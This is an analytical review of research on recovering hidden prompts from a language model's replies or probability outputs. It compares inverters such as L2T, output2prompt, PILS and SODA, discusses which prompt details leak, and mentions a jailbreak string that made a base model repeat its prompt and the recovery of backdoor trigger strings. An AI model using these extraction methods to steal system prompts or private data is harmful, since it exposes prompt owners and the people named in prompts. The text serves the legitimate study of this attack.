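Suppose a model answers "50" to either question with probability 0.9, and people ask about the states 30 times as often as they ask for the subtraction. By Bayes' rule, seeing the reply leaves the odds at 30 to 1 in favor of the states question. An inverter that always guesses the states question is right only when someone asked it, so its exact match rate on these two prompts depends only on how often each appears in the test.

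A longer reply, such as "There are 50 states in the United States", rules out the subtraction as the prompt but does little to distinguish "How many states are there in the USA?" from "How many states does the US have?" Output2prompt often produces a prompt with the same meaning as the true one but different wording. For example, for a prompt about which way of studying for a test "has been shown to be the most effective", its guess was "What is the most effective study method for a test?"

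Searching for the prompt that makes a reply most likely doesn't reliably recover the true prompt. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) calculated how likely GPT-2 was to write "Your face is ugly" after various prompts. The probability was about 6 in a million after "Your face is pretty", but 39% after a meaningless string that their search had found. In tests on 30 real prompts and replies, the search never found the true prompt. When it started from the text of the reply, though, it nearly always found another prompt that made the reply at least as likely. Longer searches tended to produce guesses that made the reply more likely but resembled the true prompt less.

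Text from greedy decoding may also fail to identify a single prompt, because different prompts can produce the same reply. SODA, the later search method from Skapars and colleagues, scores a candidate prompt by comparing the probabilities of two tokens at each position in the reply. It subtracts the probability of the observed token from that of the most likely token, then adds up the differences. The total is zero for the true prompt and for any other prompt that would produce the same reply. Longer replies leave fewer such prompts, which is why 50 tokens seemed to be enough to identify the very short random strings in SODA's tests. Two natural sentences with the same meaning are much harder to tell apart from their replies than two random strings.

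Trained inverters handle the ambiguity better because they have learned which prompts people tend to write. They would rarely output a meaningless string, even one that explained the reply well. But these learned patterns can't help them choose between two equally common ways of asking the same thing.

*PTP* treats the ambiguity as an advantage and samples several guesses at the prompt for each reply. It prints seven guesses for one reply about researching competitors' prices. One is the exact prompt, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", and another is a question about what tactics a company could use to do the same thing. Qwen's replies to rebuilt prompts had a BLEU score of 64.9 when compared with the original replies.

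Prompts that produce the same text may still be distinguishable by the model's hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found that these states differed even between prompts designed to produce the same next token.

Collecting more replies doesn't help if they are all the same. In one of Li and Klabjan's tests, the hidden instructions told the model to act as an artist, draw whatever object the user named in ASCII characters, and explain nothing. When the user named a cat, all five replies were the same drawing. From these replies, their method inferred a request for ASCII art of a cat but missed the instruction to draw any object and the ban on explanations.

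## On equal terms, do distributions reveal more than text?

Text can't contain more information about a prompt than the distributions that produced it. It is less clear whether inverters recover more from distributions in practice, because they did far better with distributions in some experiments and better with text in others. The experiments differ in how many replies or generation steps the inverter received, how many prompts it trained on, and which scores the researchers emphasized. No published comparison on ordinary prompts seems to hold all of these equal.

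### Four comparisons that disagree

The table shows one comparison from each of four papers. The target is always a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. "Steps" means the number of tokens or distributions the inverter received from each reply.

| Paper | Input | Replies | Steps | Training prompts | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Distribution | 1 | 1 | 2.3 million | 58.3 | 23.4% |
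| | Text | 1 | up to 64 | probably 2.3 million | 25.6 | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distribution | 1 | 1 | 2 million | 53.4 | 26.6% |
| | Text | 64 | up to 64 | 30,000 | 56.8 | 21.1% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Distributions | 1 | 64 | 2 million | 79.4 | 51.1% |
| | Text | 64 | up to 64 | 30,000 | 56.8 | 21.1% |
| *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* | Distribution | 1 | 1 | 15,000 per collection | 21.5 | 0.05% |
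| | Text | 1 | up to 256 | 15,000 per collection | 35.3 | 4.0% |

Most of the change between the first two papers comes from the number of replies. L2T's BLEU is in the fifties in both papers, while the score for text rises from 25.6 with one reply to 56.8 with 64. Zhang and colleagues also tested output2prompt with fewer replies, and it needed 32 to overtake L2T on BLEU.

In the third paper, the large lead for distributions comes from using many steps. With one step, PILS did about as well as output2prompt on both measures. The extra steps also reveal the words of the reply, so at 64 steps PILS uses both probabilities and text, while output2prompt uses only text.

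The training sets in that comparison were very unequal, because Nazir and colleagues took output2prompt's scores from the earlier paper. Nobody seems to have published scores for output2prompt trained on two million prompts.

### Why text wins when training data is scarce

In the fourth paper, both inverters had little training data, and output2prompt, which uses generated text, did better than L2T, which uses next-token distributions. Output2prompt rebuilt about 160 of the 4,000 test prompts exactly and L2T rebuilt 2, although L2T made 25 passes through its training prompts and output2prompt made one.

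Text had a higher BLEU score than L2T on seven of the eight prompt collections. The gap was widest on Alpaca, where text scored 34.6 and L2T scored 12.4. On the eighth, Self-Instruct, the two were almost equal. Both did far better on the collection of mathematical questions than on any other, which raises their averages. Without it, the averages would be 28.6 for text and 15.5 for L2T.

The explanation Zhang and colleagues suggest is that a pretrained model is easier to fine-tune on text than on logits. T5's earlier training on text prepares output2prompt to process its input, while L2T has to learn from its training pairs what its input means. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, L2T had more than 2,000 times as many training examples as output2prompt, counting repeats.

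The fourth comparison also differs in its target. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 50,000 examples from each collection so that its replies would follow the prompts more closely. The fine-tuning may have made the replies more informative, but it could also have changed the distributions, so it isn't clear which inverter benefited more.

### The winner changes with the test prompts

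Nazir and colleagues ran output2prompt on two collections unlike its training data. The table compares output2prompt with L2T++, the version of L2T optimized for Llama 2 Chat.

| Test prompts | L2T++, BLEU | output2prompt, BLEU | L2T++, exact match | output2prompt, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | 58.3 | 56.8 | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| Alpaca Code | 44.4 | 61.2 | 8.2% | 16.9% |
| Anthropic HH | 25.6 | 17.9 | 6.6% | 1.2% |

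Sixty-four replies revealed much more of the prompt than one distribution did on programming requests, but clearly less on Anthropic HH. Whole replies often echo a programming request, while refusals of toxic Anthropic HH prompts may be too similar to show which prompt led to them.

The result also depends on the target model. On the base version of Llama 2, which often repeats its prompt, output2prompt rebuilt 41.0% of familiar prompts exactly, compared with 28.5% for L2T.

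For an attacker, equal terms might mean an equal number of queries, and text requires far fewer than distributions do. Output2prompt needs 64 queries, compared with 512,000 to measure a full distribution with a logit bias. PILS's smaller input still takes about 67,000 queries for each generation step.

### One inverter, three scores

Papers also report different results for L2T on familiar prompts to Llama 2 Chat. The ranges in the table are one standard error on each side.

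| Where the score appears | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazir and colleagues, plain L2T | 51.7 | 70.9 | 17.0% ± 2.7 |
| Morris and colleagues | 58.3 | 75.8 | 23.4% ± 2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 53.4 | 75.7 | 26.6% ± 1.4 |

The gap between 23.4% and 26.6% is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The smaller standard error in the last row implies a test on about 1,000 prompts, the number Zhang and colleagues used for output2prompt, so they probably reran L2T themselves. Morris and colleagues also report a rate of 26.6%, but for the base version of Llama 2. The match is probably a coincidence, because the other scores in the two rows differ.

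The 17.0% for the plain version of L2T is more than three standard errors below 26.6%, so chance doesn't easily explain it. That version may come from an earlier draft of Morris and colleagues' paper. The paper's text still gives the chat model's BLEU as 52, although its results table lists 58.3.

Whether text or distributions appear to reveal more depends on which L2T score is used as the baseline. Output2prompt's 21.1% is higher than the lowest L2T score, 17.0%, but lower than the highest, 26.6%. The apparent gain from using more steps also depends on the baseline. PILS's 51.1% is three times the lowest L2T score but less than twice the highest.

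### High similarity without exact matches

Even within Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which method did better depends on the measure. Output2prompt scored higher on BLEU and token F1, while L2T scored higher on exact match by nearly three standard errors. L2T's inexact guesses were further from the original prompts. If each exact match counts as a BLEU of 100, the inexact guesses averaged 36.5 for L2T and 45.2 for output2prompt.

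Zhang and colleagues emphasize a third measure, embedding cosine similarity, on which output2prompt scored 96.7 and L2T 93.5. These scores look close to perfect, but guesses with no exact matches can also score above 90:

| Source of the guesses | BLEU | Exact match | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Morris and colleagues* | | | |
| GPT-3.5, from the 100 most likely tokens | 4.0 | 0% | 77.9 |
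| Text inverter, one reply | 25.6 | 0% | 90.2 |
| L2T | 58.3 | 23.4% | 93.6 |
| Best jailbreak, base Llama 2 | 54.4 | 36.5% | 88.8 |
| *Zhang and colleagues* | | | |
| Language model with two solved examples | 25.9 | 4.0% | 94.1 |
| L2T | 53.4 | 26.6% | 93.5 |
| output2prompt | 56.8 | 21.1% | 96.7 |

The text inverter that never recovered a prompt exactly scored only 3.4 points below L2T on cosine similarity. It also scored higher on cosine similarity than a jailbreak that recovered more than a third of prompts word for word, although the jailbreak targeted the base model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a language model given two solved examples matched L2T on cosine similarity but had less than half its BLEU score.

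Cosine similarity is a poor measure of how much of a prompt survives, because a guess can score high by keeping the prompt's subject even if it loses a name or the exact wording. The number of replies needed to match one distribution also depends on the measure. Output2prompt overtook L2T with 2 replies on cosine similarity and with 32 on BLEU, but 64 weren't enough on exact match. Encoding the 64 replies together nearly closed the gap on exact match.

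### Why sampling can't add information

Information theory settles part of the question without any inverter. The mutual information between two things is the average number of bits that learning one reveals about the other. The data-processing inequality limits what processing can do to it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it as

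*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *t* is any function that someone applies to the data *X*. The inequality also covers sampling, as long as the random numbers have nothing to do with *Y*. If *X* is a next-token distribution, *t*(*X*) a token drawn from it and *Y* the prompt, the token can't say more about the prompt than the distribution does. Anyone who has the distribution can draw as many tokens from it as they like, so they can do everything that an observer of the tokens can do.

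Suppose one prompt gives the next token "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.55. An observer who knows both figures and sees the exact distribution can tell immediately which prompt the model received. An observer who sees only sampled tokens has to work with much weaker evidence:

1. Start with even odds between the two prompts.
2. Each time "Yes" appears, multiply the odds for the first prompt by 0.60 / 0.55, or about 1.09.
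3. Each time another token appears, multiply them by 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. (This treats all other tokens as one outcome.)
4. If the first prompt is the true one, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.6 × ln(0.60 / 0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.40 / 0.45), or about 0.0051 per draw.
5. Odds of 99 to 1 require a total of ln 99, or about 4.6, which takes about 900 draws.

That is the average case, and after 900 draws the evidence would still favour the wrong prompt about 6% of the time. Halving the gap between the two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of draws needed.

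Output2prompt's lead over L2T on BLEU is consistent with the inequality, which compares text only with the distributions that produced it. Output2prompt's 64 replies contain up to 4,096 tokens in total, and only the first token of each reply comes from the distribution that L2T receives. The rest come from later distributions, which can reveal things about the prompt that the first one doesn't. For a set of sampled replies, the inequality applies to the distributions that follow every possible beginning of a reply.

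Later tokens can also be much stronger evidence than first tokens. If replies to one prompt mention lentils 90% of the time and replies to another do so 1% of the time, a single reply that mentions lentils multiplies the odds in favor of the first prompt by 90. In the earlier example, it would take almost 900 first tokens to shift the odds that much.

Probabilities still make many attacks faster. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) found that attacks on language models needed about a thousand queries with text alone and about a hundred when the attacker also had the logits.

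### Information that an inverter can use

Skapars and colleagues ran the published test that comes closest to equal terms. On the same short random strings, their search algorithm, SODA, did far better with one full distribution than with 100 tokens of greedily decoded text.

But the text had seemed enough to identify those strings, so SODA probably failed to use information that was there. Scores like these depend on both how much information an output contains and how easily a method can extract it.

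Xu and colleagues define a quantity for what a limited observer can extract. They start with a family of predictors, *V*, which for this purpose could be all models with T5-base's design. A predictor's surprise at a prompt is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that prompt. *H*ᵥ(prompt) is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve without seeing the output, and *H*ᵥ(prompt | output) is the lowest it can achieve with the output. The usable information is the difference:

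*I*ᵥ(output → prompt) = *H*ᵥ(prompt) − *H*ᵥ(prompt | output).

In an invented example, the best predictor in the family has an average surprise of 60 bits without the output and 20 bits with it, so the output contains 40 bits of usable information for that family. If the family includes every possible predictor, the definition gives ordinary mutual information, which is the total information the output contains about the prompt.

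Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. With unlimited computing power, a reader could work out the original from the encrypted version, so the two contain the same total information. But an ordinary language-processing model can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

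Sampling may help T5 in a similar way. L2T receives a distribution as 32,000 unlabelled numbers, where the most likely token is just the largest number, whereas in a reply the same token appears as a word T5 has already learned. Unlike decryption, sampling destroys a lot of information, but what remains may be much easier for T5 to use.

This distinction helps to assess a claim by Zhang and colleagues. They argue that, given enough replies, the text contains more information than the logits for one step, which would help to explain why output2prompt can beat L2T.

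The claim is false for total information if every prompt has its own first distribution, as Skapars and colleagues expect from theoretical work on hidden states. An exact copy of the distribution would then identify the prompt, and replies could add nothing. The claim could be true if two prompts share a first distribution, or if rounding makes their distributions identical, because their replies could still differ after the first token.

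If the claim is about usable information, it can be true even if every prompt has its own distribution. Output2prompt's lead on BLEU and token F1 and the result with 15,000 training prompts per collection both fit the claim. L2T's lead on exact match fits less well, because it suggests that for some prompts one distribution gave a T5 model details that 64 replies did not.

None of these scores measures usable information directly. The definition assumes the best predictor in the family, but *Data Checklist* points out that researchers can't necessarily find it when the predictors are neural networks. They train one on the data they have and test it on other data, so the result depends on the size of the training set, especially when the network has to learn to read its input from scratch. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the possible error in an estimate typically shrinks with the square root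 of the number of examples, so the possible error with 2.3 million examples would be about a twelfth of that with 15,000.

### The missing experiment

Skapars and colleagues trained one inverter on logits and another on text under similar conditions, but both had to rebuild strings of random tokens. T5's knowledge of English helps little with that, so the design removes one of the main advantages text may have.

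A fair test would use ordinary prompts and a single set of replies. Researchers would sample several replies to each prompt and save the distribution behind every token. They would then train inverters of the same size on different parts of that record:

- no output at all, to measure how well an inverter can guess from patterns in the training prompts
- the text of one reply, and the text of all of them
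- the first distribution only
- the text of the replies together with the distribution at every step

Researchers would repeat the training with sets ranging from about 15,000 to two million prompts. To measure the effect of T5's pretraining, they would start some inverters from its pretrained weights and others from random ones. Besides exact match and token F1, they would report each inverter's average surprisal on the true prompt. Subtracting this from the average surprisal of the inverter given no model output would estimate the usable information in bits.

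Storage limits the size of the experiment but doesn't rule it out. PILS takes about 500 gigabytes to store 16 steps for each of two million prompts. At that rate, storing eight replies of 16 steps for each prompt would take about 4 terabytes. Storing Output2prompt's 64 replies of 64 tokens would take about 2 terabytes for 30,000 prompts and 128 terabytes for two million.

If an inverter recovered more of the prompt from text when trained on few prompts, but about as much from the first distribution when trained on many, the advantage of text would come mainly from being easier to learn from. If it still recovered more from 64 replies than from the first distribution after training on two million prompts, either the later steps would be adding details about the prompt or the inverter would still be failing to extract those details from the first distribution. An inverter that did worse with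 text and distributions together than with text alone would be failing to use its input, because adding the distributions can't remove any information from the text.

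## Which parts of a prompt survive best?

A guess can score well on word overlap and still lose the one detail that mattered, as in the poker example. In published examples, the task and topic usually survive, but most names and numbers don't, with the exception of countries. In the one experiment that scored such details separately for L2T, the method recovered up to 87% of countries but less than 2% of surnames.

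### Countries, names and dates

Morris and colleagues tested whether L2T could recover personal information. They wrote templates based on prompts from Instructions-2M and filled them with details from Wikipedia biographies (Wikibio) and biographies of invented people (Synthbio). They then used L2T to reconstruct each prompt from one full next-token distribution and measured how often the reconstruction contained the exact detail they had inserted.

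| Detail | Llama 2, Synthbio | Llama 2, Wikibio | Llama 2 Chat, Synthbio | Llama 2 Chat, Wikibio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 87.2% | 75.7% | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Nationality | 64.5% | 34.2% | 64.8% | 32.2% |
| Month | 15.0% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 7.7% |
| Day | 9.0% | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.5% |
| First name | 5.9% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Last name | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

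The base and chat models gave similar results. The largest gap was for months on Wikibio, but it may be due to chance, because the standard errors there imply only about 130 prompts per model and Synthbio shows no such gap.

Some of the failures are questionable. One Wikibio prompt asked about a "famous egyptian musician". L2T wrote "Egyptian" with a capital letter, and Morris and colleagues counted the nationality as lost. They also counted "feb" as lost when L2T wrote "February". This strict scoring may explain much of the difference between the two collections in how often nationalities survive, since Wikibio's details are mostly in lower case.

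At least one of the successes is questionable too. A prompt asked for the day of the week on "01. 01", and L2T produced a request to convert the date 01/01/2018 to another format. January 1 counted as correct even though the task was wrong, and people often use that date in examples.

Morris and colleagues don't report how often L2T would produce the right detail without seeing the model's output. If it always named the same country, it would be right as often as that country appeared in the test, but they don't give those frequencies. Guessing could explain most of the 87% only if one country dominated the prompts or the rest of a prompt revealed the country. To check, researchers could give L2T the distribution from another prompt built on the same template and count how often it still named the original country.

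Random guessing would get the month of a date right about 8% of the time and the day about 3% of the time. L2T did somewhat better than that on most of the tests. If all the true years were in the 1900s, a random year from that century would be right 1% of the time, about as often as L2T was. The tests therefore give little evidence that L2T can recover years.

### Near misses

Exact scoring also hides partial recoveries. Several of L2T's wrong guesses resemble the true detail:

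| In the prompt | In the guess |
|---|---|
| Andrejs Kisins | André |
| raoul | Ray |
| Bessy Boot | Betty |
| Aung | Bao |
| Qatari | Quakerism |
| Charles "Chick" Evans | Charles E. Chen |

Most of these guesses begin with the same letter or letters as the original. "Bao" and "Aung" don't, but both are Asian names. The distributions probably contained some information about the spelling or origin of these names, though not enough for L2T to identify them. Other guesses don't clearly resemble the original. For example, "Frederiksen" became "christian doe". Morris and colleagues didn't measure how often near misses occurred.

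### What L2T keeps from one distribution

L2T often recovers the form of a question but fills it with different content. One prompt stated that John Steinbeck's "Of Mice and Men" came out in 1937 and asked whether it followed that Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize that year. L2T's guess kept the form of the argument but was about "The Catcher in the Rye", the year 1951 and the Pulitzer Prize.

The wrong details are consistent with one another, because "The Catcher in the Rye" did come out in 1951. Morris and colleagues point out that T5, the model inside L2T, had already learned such facts. After picking the wrong novel, it could supply that novel's correct author and date. They also found that the raw probabilities favoured neither title. The probabilities of other tokens could still have contained a trace of the true title.

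The same pattern appears in the entity test. One prompt began "Published November" and asked the model to remove the spaces between words. L2T recovered the instruction exactly but replaced the opening with "Displaying 1 to 12 of 12". L2T can also lose the task. Two prompts asked whether a given name was male or female. L2T recovered the task in different words for "frederiksen", but for "Aung" it guessed a request to calculate the average hexadecimal value of a string.

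**Answer options.** L2T recovered the options "unacceptable" and "acceptable", in the right order, in the grammar question about playing soccer. It also recovered the options "Yes, no, or maybe?" in a question about a failed driving test. Lists like these are common in collections of instructions, so L2T may only need to recognize the task to fill them in.

Morris and colleagues note that, in all seven of their randomly chosen examples, L2T was right about whether the prompt ended in punctuation. It was also right in the 15 examples they print from the entity test. Many of these prompts end in a question mark, which is easy to get right once L2T has identified the prompt as a question. The end of a prompt may also have an especially strong effect on the next token. For example, a base model may continue a sentence that has no closing punctuation.

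**Topic.** L2T usually recovers the general topic, but it can lose how the ideas relate. For a question about how workplace policies affect unconscious bias, it recovered most of the important words but guessed a question about how unconscious bias affects workplace policies. For a prompt requesting an essay on the importance of emotions in decision-making, it guessed an essay on the importance of empathy.

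**Names and numbers.** In one shopping problem, Qahtani buys three loaves of bread at $2 each, and the question is how much Sally will spend. The names presumably differ because Morris and colleagues put the surname into an existing problem about Sally and changed only the first mention. L2T recovered Sally but not Qahtani, and it replaced the bread with two bags of candy and three bags of chips. The numbers 2 and 3 both appear in the guess, but they now count different things, and the guess gives no prices, so the problem can't be solved.

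Guesses made from a model's internal state show a similar pattern. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes inverters that received a single hidden state from Llama 3. The best inverter scored only 13 BLEU on prompts unlike its training data. The researchers read the guesses and concluded that the inverters tended to keep the structure of the input but often missed key words.

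### What output2prompt keeps from text

Even when output2prompt rewords a prompt, it can recover some parts exactly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt consisted of a statement that the sun had come out from behind the clouds, a question about the effect, and two answer options. Output2prompt merged the statement and the question into a single question, but reproduced both answer options word for word.

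Four of the prompts printed in the output2prompt paper list answer options, 13 in total. Output2prompt recovered 10 of them from Llama 2 Chat's replies. For a question about how to clean a dirty pan, it repeated the first option and omitted the second. For a question about where a speaker came from, it omitted "None of the above choices" and added "(drumroll please)", presumably from one of the replies.

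Generated text can also preserve names and unusual phrases. Output2prompt recovered the review "Nice Good apk" exactly, which it could hardly have guessed just from knowing common prompts. Another prompt asked for a title for an article about IBM's plan to buy Venetica Corp. The guess included both company names but left out one company's home town and the day of the announcement. A good title would probably name the companies, but it wouldn't need the other two details.

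PILS also rewords some prompts. In one example from Nazir and colleagues, the prompt was a request for an email telling a friend about vacation plans and asking what to do there. PILS's guess kept the friend, the vacation and the request for advice, but added that the trip was "next month".

Meaning seems to transfer between target models better than wording does. In tests of *PTP*, BLEU fell sharply when an inverter trained on Qwen3-0.6B received replies from Llama 2 Chat instead. Cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84, although this measure is often high even for poor guesses.

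### Instructions that the replies don't reveal

Some prompts contain few-shot examples, which are worked examples of the task. Zhang and colleagues warn that output2prompt may fail to recover such examples exactly, but they don't report testing this. The warning is plausible because many different examples can teach the same pattern. If a prompt shows three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model may reply to a fourth review with only a label. An observer could infer the task and the format from such replies, but not the original three reviews.

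Restrictions on output are hard to recover because the evidence for them is something missing from the replies. Suppose that 30% of replies to a request for code would contain no explanation without a ban on explanations, and 99% would contain none with one. Five independent replies without explanations would multiply the odds that the prompt contained a ban by (0.99 / 0.30)⁵, or about 390. They still wouldn't show whether the prompt said "Do not write explanations" or "Reply only with code".

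Li and Klabjan's method did worse on 100 role-playing prompts than on a mixed set, with cosine similarity 4.8% lower under one embedding model and 11.9% lower under another. Many of the role-playing prompts restrict the output, and Li and Klabjan attribute the drop to these restrictions and the prompts' complexity. But they scored whole prompts, so the scores don't show how often the guesses left out the restrictions.

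Conditional instructions may have no visible effect until something triggers them. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that tells a model to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user enters "CHANGE". They expect output2prompt to recover only the first role if the observer doesn't know the keyword.

The same problem appears in milder form in their real examples. One prompt told a programming assistant to answer in the language of the question. The published guesses include the assistant's role and technical skills but not this rule. The observer asked every question in English, so the replies gave no sign of the rule.

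Formatting rules can disappear in the same way. A prompt for GitHub Copilot told the model to plan in pseudocode, put its code in a single block and use Markdown. Output2prompt recovered the assistant's name and many of its tasks, but none of these rules. The assistant had been asked to describe itself, suggest questions and uses, and compare itself with ChatGPT, but not to write code, which would have made the rules relevant.

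An inactive instruction could still slightly change the model's probabilities, as a secret PIN did in Bhardwaj and Kaya's lists of random numbers. An inverter that uses distributions might therefore detect instructions that don't visibly affect the text. Nobody seems to have tested this for conditional instructions.

### Scores for separate parts of a prompt

No published study appears to score instructions, names and formatting rules separately within the same prompts. *PTP*, for example, reports scores only for whole prompts, although it states that the inverter needs some fine-tuning on real prompts to recover their formatting.

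Besides the entity test, the closest measurement comes from Skapars and colleagues, who ran their search algorithm, SODA, on 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained private information. SODA never recovered a complete message. It put 2.6% of all tokens in the right positions, but less than 1% of the private tokens. It recovered 139 private tokens, including 9 from passwords and 15 from ID card numbers, while a trained inverter recovered only 4.

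Private details were harder to recover than the surrounding words, even for SODA, a method that hadn't learned which prompts are common. Skapars and colleagues suspect that the other methods they tested did worse than SODA because private details consist of uncommon tokens.

### Why some details survive better than others

A detail may be more likely to survive if it affects the model's reply, if it is common in training data, or if it consists of a few common tokens. The published results allow only a rough test of these explanations, because a detail often has more than one of these properties.

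In both of the printed examples that test countries, the answer depends on the country, but the surname Qahtani doesn't affect the total in the shopping problem. The answer to the question about Steinbeck would be no for either novel, since neither won its author the prize in that year.

Sometimes a detail affects the answer, but the answer fits many other possibilities too. For example, if a model answers that a name is male, that rules out only about half of all names. Other details affect the reply too late for L2T, which receives only the distribution for the first token. One prompt asked for the correct punctuation of "Meet Bessy Boot 1889", and the year belongs near the end of the answer.

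There is also evidence against this explanation. "Qatari" was central to a question about the Qatari independence movement, but L2T turned it into "Quakerism".

**Common details.** An inverter can lose a rare name even when the distribution favours it. In an invented example, suppose the evidence from the distribution favours "Qahtani" over "Sally" by 20 to 1, but "Sally" is 1,000 times as common in the training prompts. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of "Sally", so the inverter writes "Sally". Instructions-2M covers only a narrow range of personal information, and Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied training data might help.

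Some country questions may also closely match prompts in L2T's training data, because the templates came from the same collection. Countries could therefore be easier to recover here than in new questions. Being common isn't enough to make a word easy to recover, since month names are common too and L2T recovered only 8% to 18% of them.

Text can also be easier to recover when it resembles the target model's training data. Skapars and colleagues suggest that this is why SODA did better on children's stories than on Reddit comments. The target model had trained on such stories, so its output may contain more information about them.

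Adding a penalty for unnatural guesses to SODA raised exact match by only 2.4 points on children's stories and 1.1 points on Reddit comments. SODA therefore didn't depend on a built-in preference for natural guesses to recover natural text better than random tokens. These texts were at most 10 tokens long, so the penalty could matter more for longer prompts.

Unusual names often consist of several tokens, and an inverter has to get all of them right to recover the name. If a surname has four tokens and the inverter has a 60% chance of getting each token right once it has the earlier ones right, it will recover the whole surname only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

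This could explain part of the difference between countries and surnames, but not the results for dates. Months are common words, and Llama 2 splits years into single digits, which are also common, yet L2T recovered years about as rarely as surnames.

Rare tokens can survive when the output depends heavily on them. In a preliminary test, Skapars and colleagues used SODA on a model trained to misbehave when its input contained certain secret strings. Attackers choose rare strings for this purpose, but each string has a large effect on what the model writes. SODA recovered six of these strings exactly, each in fewer than 1,000 search steps.

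A detail's effect on the reply seems to best explain whether it survives, but it doesn't account for every case. To separate the explanations, researchers could put the same countries, surnames and years into two sets of prompts, one where the detail determines the first word of the answer and one where it doesn't affect the answer. If countries survived only in the first set, their high recovery rate would come mainly from their role in the question. If they survived equally well in both, how common they are would be a better explanation.

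The table below lists the evidence for each type of content.

| Content | What the observer had | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | One full distribution | 76% to 87% recovered | Measured, but with no baseline for guessing |
| Nationalities | One full distribution | 32% to 65% recovered | Measured, but strict scoring may lower the rate |
| First names and surnames | One full distribution | 1% to 6% recovered | Measured, with near misses shown only in examples |
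| Days and months | One full distribution | 7% to 18% recovered | Measured, but with few prompts for months |
| Years | One full distribution | 1% to 2% recovered | Measured, and about what random guessing could achieve |
| Private details such as passwords | Model output and the target's weights | Less than 1% of tokens recovered | Measured on synthetic messages |
| Task and topic | One full distribution, or 64 replies | Usually recovered | Examples only |
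| Closing punctuation | One full distribution | Correct in 22 of 22 examples | Examples only |
| Answer options | 64 replies | 10 of 13 recovered | Four examples |
| Exact wording | 64 replies | Often changed | Measured for whole prompts |
| Restrictions on output | 5 replies | Often hard to recover | Scores for whole prompts and a few examples |
| Formatting rules | 64 replies | Can disappear completely | A few examples |
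| Few-shot examples | 64 replies | Exact recovery unlikely | A warning from researchers, with no test |
| Conditional instructions that nothing triggered | 64 replies | Probably lost | A hypothetical case and one real example |

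## How do chat training, system prompts and prompt length change recovery?

Most of the scores so far come from short user prompts to one chat model, Llama 2 Chat. Inverters recover much more of the prompt from the base model's generated text than from the chat model's, but at most slightly more from a single next-token distribution. System prompts are much harder to recover than user prompts. In one test on 500 system prompts, the best inverter recovered two exactly.

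### Base and chat versions of Llama 2

A base model has learned only to continue text. Further training, usually on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies, turns it into a chat model. The table shows how many familiar prompts each inverter rebuilt exactly for the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Inverter | What it received | Base | Chat | Gap in points |
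|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | One distribution | 26.6% | 23.4% | 3.2 |
| PILS, one step | One compressed distribution | 27.0% | 24.3% | 2.7 |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps | 32 compressed distributions | 51.2% | 45.4% | 5.8 |
| output2prompt | 64 replies | 41.0% | 21.1% | 19.9 |

L2T's gap is smaller than its standard error of about 3.9 points, so it may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report a similarly small gap for L2T, 28.5% against 26.6%. Output2prompt rebuilt almost twice as many prompts from base replies as from chat replies, a gap nearly ten times its standard error. This comparison understates the gap, because output2prompt received up to 64 tokens of each chat reply but at most 32 tokens of each base reply.

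This is probably because base models often repeat their prompts, while chat models have been trained to answer them. Even if a base model repeats the whole prompt in only 5% of its replies, the chance that at least one of 64 replies contains it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. L2T benefits less from repetition because it receives only the probabilities for the first token, before any repetition has begun.

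With their best jailbreak string, Morris and colleagues got the base model to repeat 61.5% of Alpaca Code prompts and 64.5% of Anthropic HH prompts exactly. They got no exact repeats from the chat model, but its test was harder because they gave it the prompt as a system instruction and told it not to reveal that prompt. For the base model, they only added the jailbreak string after the prompt.

Morris and colleagues suggest that chat training may reduce the information in next-token probabilities, but they base this on the lower of their two BLEU scores for the chat model, 52. The other, 58.3, is close to the base model's 59.2.

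Results on Anthropic HH also give little support to the idea. Plain L2T had a token F1 of 55.8 on the base model and 40.6 on the chat model, but the optimized version, L2T++, scored 54.2 on the same chat model. Most of the drop with plain L2T therefore came from the inverter.

### When chat replies reveal more

With several generation steps, the effect of chat training depends on the kind of prompt. The table shows exact match for PILS inverters trained on 16 steps.

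| Test prompts | Steps in testing | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca Code | 16 | 34.6% | 23.4% |
| Alpaca Code | 32 | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| Anthropic HH | 16 | 27.8% | 6.6% |
| Anthropic HH | 32 | 35.4% | 9.9% |

On programming requests, recovery is at first worse from the chat model than from the base model, but later becomes better, probably because the chat model's replies often open with a pleasantry before restating the task. Chat training seems to delay the information here rather than remove it.

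On Anthropic HH, prompt recovery stays far worse for the chat model, which often refuses, than for the base model. The base model was not trained to refuse, so it can repeat or extend the prompt.

Chat training also makes it harder to reuse an inverter on a larger model from the same family. When Morris and colleagues tested L2T on the 13-billion-parameter models instead of the 7-billion-parameter ones, token F1 fell by 23 points for the base version and 32 for the chat version. This may be because separate chat training makes the two models' probabilities less alike.

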